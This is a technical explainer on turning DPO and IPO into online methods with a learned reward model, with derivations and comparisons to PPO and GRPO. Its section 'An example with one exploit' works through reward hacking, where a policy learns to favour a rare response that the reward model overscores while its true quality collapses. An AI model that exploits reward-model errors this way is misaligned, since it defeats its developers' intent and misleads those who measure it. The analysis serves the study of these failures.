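# Running DPO and other offline preference methods online with a learned reward model: design choices, failures and comparison with PPO

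## How an offline preference method is turned into an online one

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an offline method, in which people compare a fixed set of responses once and the model trains on those comparisons without generating any text. The same loss can also be used online, where the model writes new responses as it trains and a second network, the reward model, scores them. Online DPO brings back much of the machinery of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which DPO was designed to simplify, and it competes directly with the standard RLHF algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

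The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, which gives a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model used to measure how far the policy has moved. It is usually the model that training starts from, which has already been through supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

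The raw data are judgements that response $y_w$ is better than response $y_l$ for prompt $x$, because people are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early trials labellers could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such judgements to scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden quality $r^*(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap:

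$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation relies on this.

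Nobody can observe $r^*$, so engineers train a network $r_\phi$ to approximate it. They take the supervised model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and minimise $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the human comparisons. The network's output is called the *proxy reward*. OpenAI trained a reward model this way for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), using 33,000 prompts. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs, so the team processed all the pairs from one prompt together. The resulting 6-billion-parameter model predicted its own labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with one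 another (72.6%).

### Deriving the DPO loss

Given a reward $r$, RLHF looks for the policy that earns a high reward without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\pi(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

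This problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then rearranges to $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Nobody can use the formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

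$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone. Put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, where only the difference between two rewards matters, and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of a policy and a reference, and fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

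$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$ in proportion to $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, so pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order count for more. Without this weight, the language model could degenerate.

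The algebra is exact, but a finite dataset determines the policy only on the responses it contains. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue informally that DPO would need an infinite dataset covering every prompt and response to reach $\pi^*$. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish two mismatches between the dataset's responses and the policy's. The first is present at the start of training, because the responses may come from another model. Rafailov and colleagues addressed it by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses. The second develops during training as the policy moves away from where it started, so it can't be prevented in advance and correcting it requires new responses.

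### What PPO and GRPO do instead

PPO pursues the same objective by trial and error. It samples a batch of responses from the current policy, scores each with the reward model, subtracts a KL penalty token by token, and makes a token more likely if the outcome beat expectations. A *value network* supplies the expectation. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), it estimates the value of an incomplete response, and engineers usually initialise it from the reward model. The gap between outcome and forecast is the advantage $A_t$. Because PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, it also needs a brake. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximised

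$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ around 0.2, so that a favourable token stops contributing once it has become 20% likelier. On seven simulated robotics tasks this version averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with no clip and no penalty averaged −0.39.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes PPO's value network. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in that paper, and scores them all. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and all tokens in the response share that advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, as a separate term.

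*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) counts four models that PPO-based RLHF holds in memory at once: the policy, reference, reward model and value network. GRPO does without the value network, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Offline DPO needs only the policy and the reference, but running it online adds a reward model and requires generating text during training. Online DPO therefore needs the same three models as GRPO, so it saves memory compared with PPO but not with GRPO.

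### The online loop, with one pair worked through

One turn of the loop goes like this.

1. Draw a prompt from a pool. The prompt needs no human response and no label.
2. Sample two responses from the current policy, or more than two.
3. Score each response with the reward model.
4. Form a pair, with the higher score as $y_w$ and the lower as $y_l$. With more than two samples the engineer has to choose which to pair, and one option is to set the best against the worst.
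5. Compute the DPO loss on the pair, update the policy, throw the pair away, and return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Guo and colleagues described the loop in this strict form, with new responses at every update, though their labeller was a prompted language model rather than a learned reward model. Any differentiable loss on pairs can replace the DPO loss in step 5. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), for instance, uses the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$.

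Suppose the policy has trained for a while with $\beta=0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used for DPO, and now writes responses A and B. The numbers here are invented but plausible.

| | Proxy reward | $\log\pi_\theta$ | $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | −40.0 | −42.0 | +2.0 |
| B | 0.6 | −41.0 | −40.0 | −1.0 |

A scores higher, so A is $y_w$. The log-ratios differ by 3.0, so multiplying by $\beta$ gives a margin of 0.30. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.30)=0.554$ and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.30)=0.426$. At the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical, every pair has a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5, so the policy has already learned a little about this comparison. If the reward model had scored B higher, the loss would have been 0.854 and the weight 0.574.

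That calculation uses only the sign of the reward gap, not its size of 1.2. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 1.2 means a 77% chance that A is better. A soft label would include that probability in the loss, whereas a hard label discards it. GRPO with a group of two would lose the same information, since normalising two scores by their own mean and standard deviation gives +1 and −1 whatever the gap. DPO restrains later updates by shrinking its weight on the pair as the policy comes to favour A over B more strongly than the reference does. GRPO's advantages stay at ±1, and a separate KL term restrains the policy.

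With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight shrinks slowly. It falls from 0.5 to 0.25 only when the log-ratio gap reaches about 11, which means the odds of A against B have grown about 59,000-fold relative to the reference. An offline run that makes several passes over its data can widen a pair's gap that much, even after the policy has stopped generating anything like either response, whereas an online run discards the pair after one step.

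Step 5 uses only part of the gradient of the expected loss. The parameters $\theta$ determine both which responses are sampled and the loss on them, so the full gradient would include a term for how an update changes the sampling. Guo and colleagues omit this term and treat the sampled, labelled pair as fixed data. In this respect, online DPO is a sequence of small supervised problems, each on responses sampled from the latest policy. PPO's gradient, by contrast, comes entirely from the effect of $\theta$ on sampling.

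### Three things that "online" can mean

"Online" can refer to where a training run's responses came from, when they were labelled, or whether the labeller is updated during training. Papers differ on which of these makes a run online.

Guo and colleagues call training online if the current policy generates the responses and a preference function labels them immediately. That function may be a person, a reward model or another language model. They use a separate term, *on-policy*, for data in which the current policy generated both responses in a pair, regardless of how the pair was labelled. Xiong and colleagues reserve "online" for runs that collect new human judgements during training. By their definition, PPO with a fixed reward model is offline, even though it generates new responses throughout. Ziegler and colleagues likewise called a PPO run offline when its reward model learned only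 from the original model's samples. A DPO loop with a frozen reward model is therefore online by Guo and colleagues' definition but offline by Xiong and colleagues'.

| Procedure | Author of the responses | Arrival of the labels | Labeller retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | An earlier model | Before training | No labeller in the loop |
| DPO in rounds, fixed reward model | The policy at the start of the round | Between rounds | No |
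| Online DPO, fixed reward model | The current policy | At every update | No |
| PPO or GRPO, fixed reward model | The current policy, or one a few steps old | With every batch | No |
| Ziegler and colleagues' online variant | The current policy, or one a few steps old | Scores with every batch, human labels throughout | Yes, 19 times |

Whether a policy learns from its own responses is also a matter of degree. *Staleness* is the number of updates between the policy that wrote a response and the policy now learning from it. Offline training leaves the responses fixed, semi-online training regenerates them after a set number of updates, and fully online training keeps staleness at zero. Wang and colleagues classify DPO in rounds as on-policy, although only the first update of each round strictly is. PPO is seldom fully on-policy either. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch,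 so the later passes learned from slightly stale responses. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* avoided this by making only one update per batch.

### Why a frozen reward model brings the mismatch back

Offline DPO trains on reliable labels for responses that the policy no longer generates. Sampling from the current policy fixes that mismatch. However, the reward model was trained on an older set of responses, so if it is frozen, its labels become less reliable as the policy changes. Guo and colleagues make the same point about every method that takes its online feedback from a reward model.

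Training can move a policy far from its starting model. Xiong and colleagues cite PPO runs at Anthropic in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25. Since KL divergence is an average log-ratio, a typical response from the trained policy is about $e^{25}$ (some 70 billion) times likelier under that policy than under the starting model. If a reward model is trained on samples from the starting model, its training data will contain almost nothing like that response. The tests that developers usually run on reward models don't measure accuracy on such unfamiliar responses. When OpenAI's team tested whether its reward models generalised, it held out a group of labellers, and accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. This result measures how well the models transfer to new labellers, but it is little evidence of how well they transfer to new kinds of response.

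Ziegler and colleagues had tested this difficulty fairly directly in 2019. They ran PPO on fresh samples in both arms of their experiment. In one arm, the reward model learned only from the original model's text. In the other, people kept labelling the policy's output as it changed, and the reward model was retrained 19 times after its initial fit. On a summarisation task, labellers preferred the policy from the retraining arm 71% of the time, and the policy from the other arm often wrote inaccurate summaries. On two tasks that involved continuing a text in a given style, retraining made no real difference (50% to 50% for positive sentiment, 48% to 52% for vivid description). The style tasks needed very little data, so a fixed reward model may be enough when the desired quality is easy to recognise.

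*DeepSeekMath* compares offline and online sampling with a labeller that cannot go stale, because correctness is decided by checking the final answer. The paper fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, sampled either from the starting model or from the current policy. The two versions performed alike early on, but the one trained on fresh solutions pulled clearly ahead once the policy had moved away from its starting point. A learned reward model loses some of this benefit because it can go stale as the policy changes. The paper also tried retraining the reward model between rounds of GRPO, on new samples mixed with 10% of the old data. Scores rose, mostly in the first of two rounds, but the procedure reset the reference policy at the same time, so the gain can't be credited to the better labeller alone.

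There are still reasons to freeze the reward model. Retraining it requires new human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Xiong and colleagues also suggest that a reward model may generalise better than a policy trained on the same comparisons, because recognising a good answer can be simpler to learn than writing one. If so, the reward model's labels on new text are imperfect but still informative, as in semi-supervised learning. The KL coefficient $\beta$ partly controls how much training relies on these labels. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found that lowering this coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 in PPO helped with 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones, which is consistent with the idea that a better reward model remains usable when the policy moves further from the reference policy.

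### How the practice arose

Industrial RLHF was already iterative before DPO existed. Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 collected new human comparisons roughly every week, using their latest models. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 project began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and added 1.4 million of its own.

The first step toward doing something similar with DPO was RSO, a rejection sampling method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023. It trains a reward model, samples many candidates from the starting model, keeps a subset chosen to resemble draws from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and runs DPO on that subset. RSO beat plain DPO, but Xiong and colleagues pointed out that the filter can reject nearly every candidate. If an average candidate scores 1 point below the best possible one and $\beta$ is 0.1, the acceptance rate is about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000.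 In practice far fewer candidates are sampled, so the subset may resemble $\pi^*$ only loosely. Xiong and colleagues proposed approaching $\pi^*$ in stages, with each stage sampling from the result of the one before. With eleven stages, the acceptance rate at each is about 40%. This is a good argument for iteration in general, because an improved policy needs far fewer samples than the original model to produce good responses.

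In December 2023 two papers ran DPO in rounds. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) mainly argued for a different pairwise loss. They found that repeated rounds of training mattered for its results, and noted that DPO extends to "Iterative DPO" in the same way. Xiong and colleagues started from bandit theory, and their variants are less uniform than the later online loop. In one, each pair compares a response from the latest policy with one from the initial model, so only half of the data is on-policy.

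They also kept the initial model as the reference in every round, whereas concurrent work by Hoang Tran and colleagues moved the reference to the previous round's policy. Implementations still differ on this choice. Under the formula for $\pi^*$, each round multiplies its reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the result becomes the next reference, $T$ rounds give $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Tr/\beta}$, the same as a single run with coefficient $\beta/T$. The restraint on the whole run therefore weakens with each round, even though $\beta$ stays the same. Guo and colleagues' loop of February 2024 kept the supervised model as its reference and shortened each round to a single update.

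## What the loss converges to when a reward model supplies the labels

The optimal policy for PPO's objective is known to be $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, normalised. Online DPO is defined by an update rule, so we have to work out where repeated updates lead. The DPO derivation assumes that noisy human judgements decide each comparison, but in the online loop a reward model scores both responses, and the engineer must choose how to turn the scores into a label. Converting the gap between them into a probability (a soft label) gives online DPO the same target as PPO, whereas recording only which score is higher (a hard label) leaves it with no target policy.

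### The gradient that online DPO follows

Online DPO leaves out the part of the gradient that accounts for how an update changes which responses the policy samples. Guo and colleagues drop it with a stop-gradient, which treats the responses and their labels as constants.

Restoring the missing term would be harmful. That term lowers the expected loss by changing which pairs the policy generates, and a pair has a low loss when the policy already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. The policy could therefore lower its loss by generating one good answer and one terrible one.

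With the stop-gradient in place, how does the update compare with PPO's objective? Write $\Delta r$ for the gap between two responses' proxy rewards and $\Delta\hat r$ for the gap between their implicit rewards. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, put the gradient of the KL-penalised reward objective $J$ into pairwise form:

$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)\,\big(\Delta r-\Delta\hat r\big)\Big]$$

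Online DPO with soft labels moves in this direction:

$$-\nabla\mathcal{L}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_1)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_2)\big)\,\big(\sigma(\Delta r)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)\big)\Big]$$

Apart from a constant, the two expressions differ only in the sigmoid. Both are zero when the implicit gaps match the proxy gaps, but elsewhere they weight pairs differently. Suppose the proxy gap is 1 and the implicit gap is −1, so the policy ranks the pair wrongly. The error is 2 in the first formula and 0.46 in the second. If the gaps are instead 5 and 3, the error is still 2 in the first formula but only 0.04 in the second, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at those values. Online DPO therefore mostly corrects wrong or close rankings and does little to bring large gaps to the right size.

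A different sampler can partly correct this. PILAF draws some pairs from the current policy and others from two altered versions of it, one moved further from the reference and one moved closer, so that pairs with large gaps turn up more often. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO with this sampler approximately follows $\nabla J$, with a step size that varies by prompt. The guarantee weakens fast as rewards grow. If proxy rewards span a range of 1 and no implicit gap is off by more than 0.5, their bound on the relative error in a pair's weight is about 0.32. With a range of 4 and errors up to 1, the bound is about 14, which is too large to guarantee anything. In their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) at reward scales of 0.4, 1 and 4, reward-based training gained a clear advantage over online DPO as the scale rose, which fits the prediction.

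### Soft labels give online DPO the same target as PPO

Write $p=\sigma(\Delta r)$ for the soft label. The loss on a pair becomes a weighted average of the losses for the two possible outcomes:

$$\ell=-p\log\sigma(\Delta\hat r)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta\hat r),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta\hat r}=\sigma(\Delta\hat r)-p$$

The derivative is zero only when $\Delta\hat r=\Delta r$. If that holds for every pair, then $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the proxy reward $r$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$.

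This result depends on the stop-gradient, which makes the update treat the sampled pairs as fixed. At the target policy, every pair has its lowest possible loss, so changing the policy can't lower the loss on those pairs, however often each one appears. But that lowest loss is smaller for pairs with a larger proxy gap. Without the stop-gradient, the policy could still reduce its expected loss by generating more pairs with large gaps, and training would move away from the target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the target is a stationary point of online DPO, where the expected update is zero, and that it is the only solution when a fixed sampler gives every response some probability.

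Convergence to the target requires a policy flexible enough to represent it and a sampler that covers every response. Offline data fall far short of the second condition. A pairwise loss constrains only the ratios between responses that appear in the data. As Calandriello and colleagues point out, one can therefore scale down the probabilities of all those responses by the same factor, move the freed probability to responses outside the data, and leave the loss unchanged. The offline problem thus has infinitely many solutions, including some that almost never produce anything resembling the training data. Online sampling removes most of that freedom, since the policy will soon generate whatever has gained probability and the reward model will score it. The protection is weaker for responses that have become very rare. A language model's softmax never reaches zero, but a run of a few thousand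 updates will not sample a response with probability $10^{-12}$.

An engineer can apply the soft label by weighting the loss or by flipping a biased coin that labels the first response the winner with probability $p$. Both methods give the same expected update, but the coin flip adds noise. Calandriello and colleagues used weighting. They trained a preference model to output $p$ directly, and computed the loss with the responses in both orders, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$.

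### Hard labels remove the end point

With a hard label, $p$ is 1 for whichever response the reward model scores higher, however small the difference. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta\hat r$ is $\sigma(\Delta\hat r)-1$, which is negative at every finite value, so the loss always falls as $\Delta\hat r$ grows. If a policy's implicit rewards rank all responses in the same order as the reward model, doubling them lowers the loss on every pair, so no such policy can be a minimum. In the limit, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest proxy reward.

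In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved the offline version of this. If each response appears in only one pair and the policy can set each response's probability freely, every global minimiser of the DPO loss has an infinite gap between the preferred and rejected response, for any positive $\beta$. They note that $\beta$ can slow the approach to this degenerate solution but can't change it. The minimisers include policies that give almost no probability to the preferred responses, because the loss reaches its minimum once the rejected ones have zero probability. Fresh sampling makes that outcome less likely, but it doesn't make the gap finite.

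Online training with hard labels therefore ends at the policy that PPO would reach without its KL penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the theorem that, without the penalty, the optimal policy puts probability 1 on the single highest-reward response. Setting $\beta=0.1$ in a hard-label run only affects how training gets to that policy, whereas in PPO it would control how far the final policy is from the reference policy.

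Real runs stop well short of that extreme, for reasons that have little to do with the objective. The gradient weight $\sigma(-\Delta\hat r)$ shrinks as a gap grows, so if sampling frequencies stayed fixed, the log-ratio gap would eventually grow only like $\frac1\beta\log t$ after $t$ updates. As the policy concentrates on a few responses, it also samples more pairs of identical responses, which give no gradient. Then the learning rate decays or the training budget runs out. The policy's final distance from the reference depends on all these settings, so it can differ considerably between two hard-label runs with the same $\beta$.

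### IPO's finite margin and the game behind it

With hard labels, IPO's fixed target for the log-ratio gap, $1/(2\beta)$, is 5 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.5 at $\beta=1$. The loss penalises overshooting the target as much as undershooting it, so it is minimised at a finite gap and $\beta$ still controls the strength of regularisation. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, print the margin as $\beta/2$. This appears to be a typo that leaves $\beta$ uninverted, because they also describe a larger $\beta$ as stronger regularisation, whereas under the printed formula a larger $\beta$ would push the responses further apart.

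Under soft labels, the log-ratio gap that minimizes the loss for an isolated pair is $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$ for IPO and $\Delta r/\beta$ for DPO. At $\beta=0.5$, a proxy reward gap $\Delta r$ of 1 gives log-ratio gaps of 0.46 for IPO and 2 for DPO, and a proxy reward gap of 5 gives 0.99 and 10. IPO's gap for an isolated pair cannot exceed 1 at this $\beta$, however large $\Delta r$ is. The same $\beta$ therefore has different effects in the two losses, and Guo and colleagues used 1.0 for IPO and 0.1 for DPO.

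Calandriello and colleagues worked out where online IPO goes when a policy has many responses to compare. Offline IPO, with comparison responses from a fixed policy $\mu$, has the solution $\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$, where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. This is the best reply to $\mu$ for a player who wants to win comparisons without straying from the reference. Online IPO draws the comparison responses from the current policy, so $\mu$ becomes $\pi$ and the condition for a stationary point is

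$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\pi)/\beta\big)$$

The policy is now the best reply to itself. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, where neither of two players can gain by changing strategy alone. The players here are two policies, each rewarded for producing the preferred response and given a KL penalty for its own drift.

Calandriello and colleagues show that the expected online IPO update points in the same direction as the self-play update, in which a policy follows the gradient of its win rate against a frozen copy of itself. IPO with a stop-gradient therefore follows a policy gradient, but of a regularised win rate rather than of expected reward. This is not true of online DPO in general. They prove that even with only two responses, the equilibrium is a stationary point of online DPO only when the two are equally good.

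The game matters most when preferences are cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, since no scalar reward can express that. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) constructs preferences for which DPO does not select the game's solution at any value of $\beta$. Labels from a scalar reward model can't contain such cycles, but online IPO still limits how much any one response can gain from them, because a win rate cannot exceed 1.

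Calandriello and colleagues tested the methods on summarisation, with a 770-million-parameter policy, 3-billion-parameter preference and reward models, and Google's PaLM 2 as judge. Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons against online DPO, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across seeds. IPO-MD, a variant that samples from a blend of the current and reference policies, was statistically indistinguishable from online IPO.

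Online IPO (79.1%) and online DPO (72.7%) both beat a policy-gradient baseline, but those figures deserve less weight. The baseline was a simple regularised policy gradient, not PPO, and the team selected it by its performance against the supervised model after 10,000 steps. For the other methods, the team picked the best checkpoint from up to 30,000 steps by win rate against that baseline.

### An example with one exploit

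Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reward model scores A and B correctly, but because of an error it gives its highest score to C. C is rare and is actually the worst of the three.

| | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | −2 |

The reference policy has an average gold reward of 0.58. Soft-label DPO and PPO's objective have the same end point, which is found by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalising. At $\beta=0.5$ the three products are $0.60\,e^2=4.43$, $0.39$ and $0.01\,e^4=0.55$, and dividing by their sum gives 0.83, 0.07 and 0.10. The IPO rows come from solving the equilibrium condition above with hard labels.

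| End point | A | B | C | Proxy | Gold | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, soft labels, $\beta=1$ | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| DPO, soft labels, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| DPO, soft labels, $\beta=0.25$ | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 1.47 | −0.43 | 1.73 |
| DPO, hard labels, any $\beta$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 4.61 |
| IPO, hard labels, $\beta=0.25$ | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
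| IPO, hard labels, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 1.61 | −0.99 | 2.43 |

The soft-label rows show reward hacking on a small scale. As $\beta$ falls, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward improves at first and then collapses. Halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the exploit's share of the policy's output from a tenth to nearly half. PPO has the same problem here because it has the same target. IPO's finite margin doesn't remove the problem, but it does mean that some value of $\beta$ gives a good end point even with hard labels.

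KL is a fairly weak penalty in a case like this because it grows with the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability increases, so C can become ten times as likely with only a modest increase in the penalty. A $\chi^2$ penalty grows with that factor itself. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a result that this penalty makes a DPO-like algorithm provably robust to over-optimisation, whereas standard DPO is not.

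The hard-label DPO row shows the result of an infinitely long run, and a finite run may look much better. With two samples per prompt, 47% of the initial draws pair A with B and only 2% contain C. Early updates therefore mostly teach the policy to prefer A to B, and gold reward rises. Once B is rare, most of the remaining informative pairs contain C and A, and C wins all of them. Stopping in the first phase gives a good policy, but detecting the end of that phase requires a measure other than the proxy reward.

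In the second phase, the gradient weight falls more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. For C to become as likely as A, the log-ratio gap between them has to reach $\log 60\approx4.1$. By then, the gradient weight on a C–A pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.11 at $\beta=0.5$, but only to 0.40 at $\beta=0.1$.

Sampling more responses also exposes the exploit sooner. With eight samples per prompt instead of two, C appears in 7.7% of the initial sets, and if the loop pairs the best response with the worst, C is almost certain to be the winner whenever it appears. If all the prompts in a batch of 128, the size that Guo and colleagues used, allowed the same kind of exploit, two samples per prompt would produce it for two or three prompts in each batch, and eight would produce it for about ten. With soft labels, the extra samples change only how fast the policy reaches its end point, but with hard labels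 and a fixed number of updates, they change how far the policy gets towards C.

### The order of rewards and their size

Hard-label DPO uses only the order of the two scores, whereas PPO also uses their size, which is sometimes valuable. If two summaries score 1.00 and 1.02, Bradley-Terry gives the second only a 50.5% chance of being better, yet a hard label treats it as the certain winner. Over many near-ties, the policy will learn whatever small biases the reward model has. PPO can also accept a slightly worse typical response in exchange for an occasional much better one, because the size of the scores shows whether that trade is worthwhile and their order alone does not.

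Discarding the size of a reward model's scores also has a benefit, because size is often the least trustworthy part of a score. Suppose the exploit C had a proxy reward of 20 instead of 2. At $\beta=0.5$, the target that PPO and soft-label DPO share would put essentially all its probability on C, up from 10%. The hard-label IPO rows wouldn't change, because C already won every comparison. Hard-label DPO's end point was already as bad as it could be, but the path of a finite run wouldn't get any worse. A method that uses only the order of the scores is insensitive to their scale and to extreme values, but errors in the ranking still affect it fully.

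A smaller benefit of pairwise losses, with hard or soft labels, is that the arbitrary constant Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores cancels within a pair. PPO's value network has to learn this constant before the advantage estimates make sense.

Engineers can choose how much of the size to use. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, arrange training losses by what they require: a full target distribution, reward values, differences between rewards, or only preferences. The third option drops the sigmoid and fits the implicit gap to the proxy gap directly:

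$$\big(\Delta\hat r-\Delta r\big)^2$$

Fisch and colleagues used this loss offline and proved that it has the same solution as the KL-penalised reward objective if the responses are diverse enough. In their experiments, it performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data. The largest gains on biased data came from a more conservative version that optimises against a family of plausible reward models at once.

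When both responses come from the current policy, with a stop-gradient on the sampling, the gradient of the squared loss is exactly proportional to $\nabla J$, so the online loop does climb the KL-penalised reward. NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimisation belongs to the same family of losses. *Reinforcement Learning* identifies the restriction to preference data as DPO's main downside, since policy-gradient methods can use any reward function. A loop that already has a reward model can avoid much of this downside by keeping the reward gap between the responses.

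### When the policy cannot represent the target

The results so far assume that the model can represent the policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If it can't, DPO and reward-based training can converge to different policies even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, because they optimise different objectives over the policies the model can represent. Shi and colleagues give an example in which online DPO stays at the reference policy.

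Their example has three responses with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, a uniform reference and $\beta=1$. The policy has one parameter, $x$, which ranges from −4 to 4. It adds $x/2$ to the logit of the first response, subtracts $x/2$ from that of the second and leaves the third unchanged. The policy can't raise the logits of both good responses together, so the KL-penalised reward is highest when it strongly favours one of them. At $x=0$ the policy equals the reference and the KL-penalised reward is 8. At $x=4$ it is about 9.9, with the first response at 87% probability and the bad one down from 33% to 12%.

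Reward-based training ends at one of the extremes, while online DPO returns to $x=0$. The two good responses tie, so comparing them pulls the policy back toward treating them equally. Comparing the first response with the bad one pushes $x$ up, and comparing the second with the bad one pushes it down. These two pushes cancel at $x=0$. When $x$ is positive, the upward push grows because the policy samples the first response more often, but the pull from the tie is stronger. Shi and colleagues prove this for the PILAF sampler, and repeating the calculation with ordinary on-policy sampling gives the same result. By symmetry, the gradient of the reward objective is also zero at $x=0$, but that point is a minimum of the objective, so any sampling noise moves reward-based training away from it.

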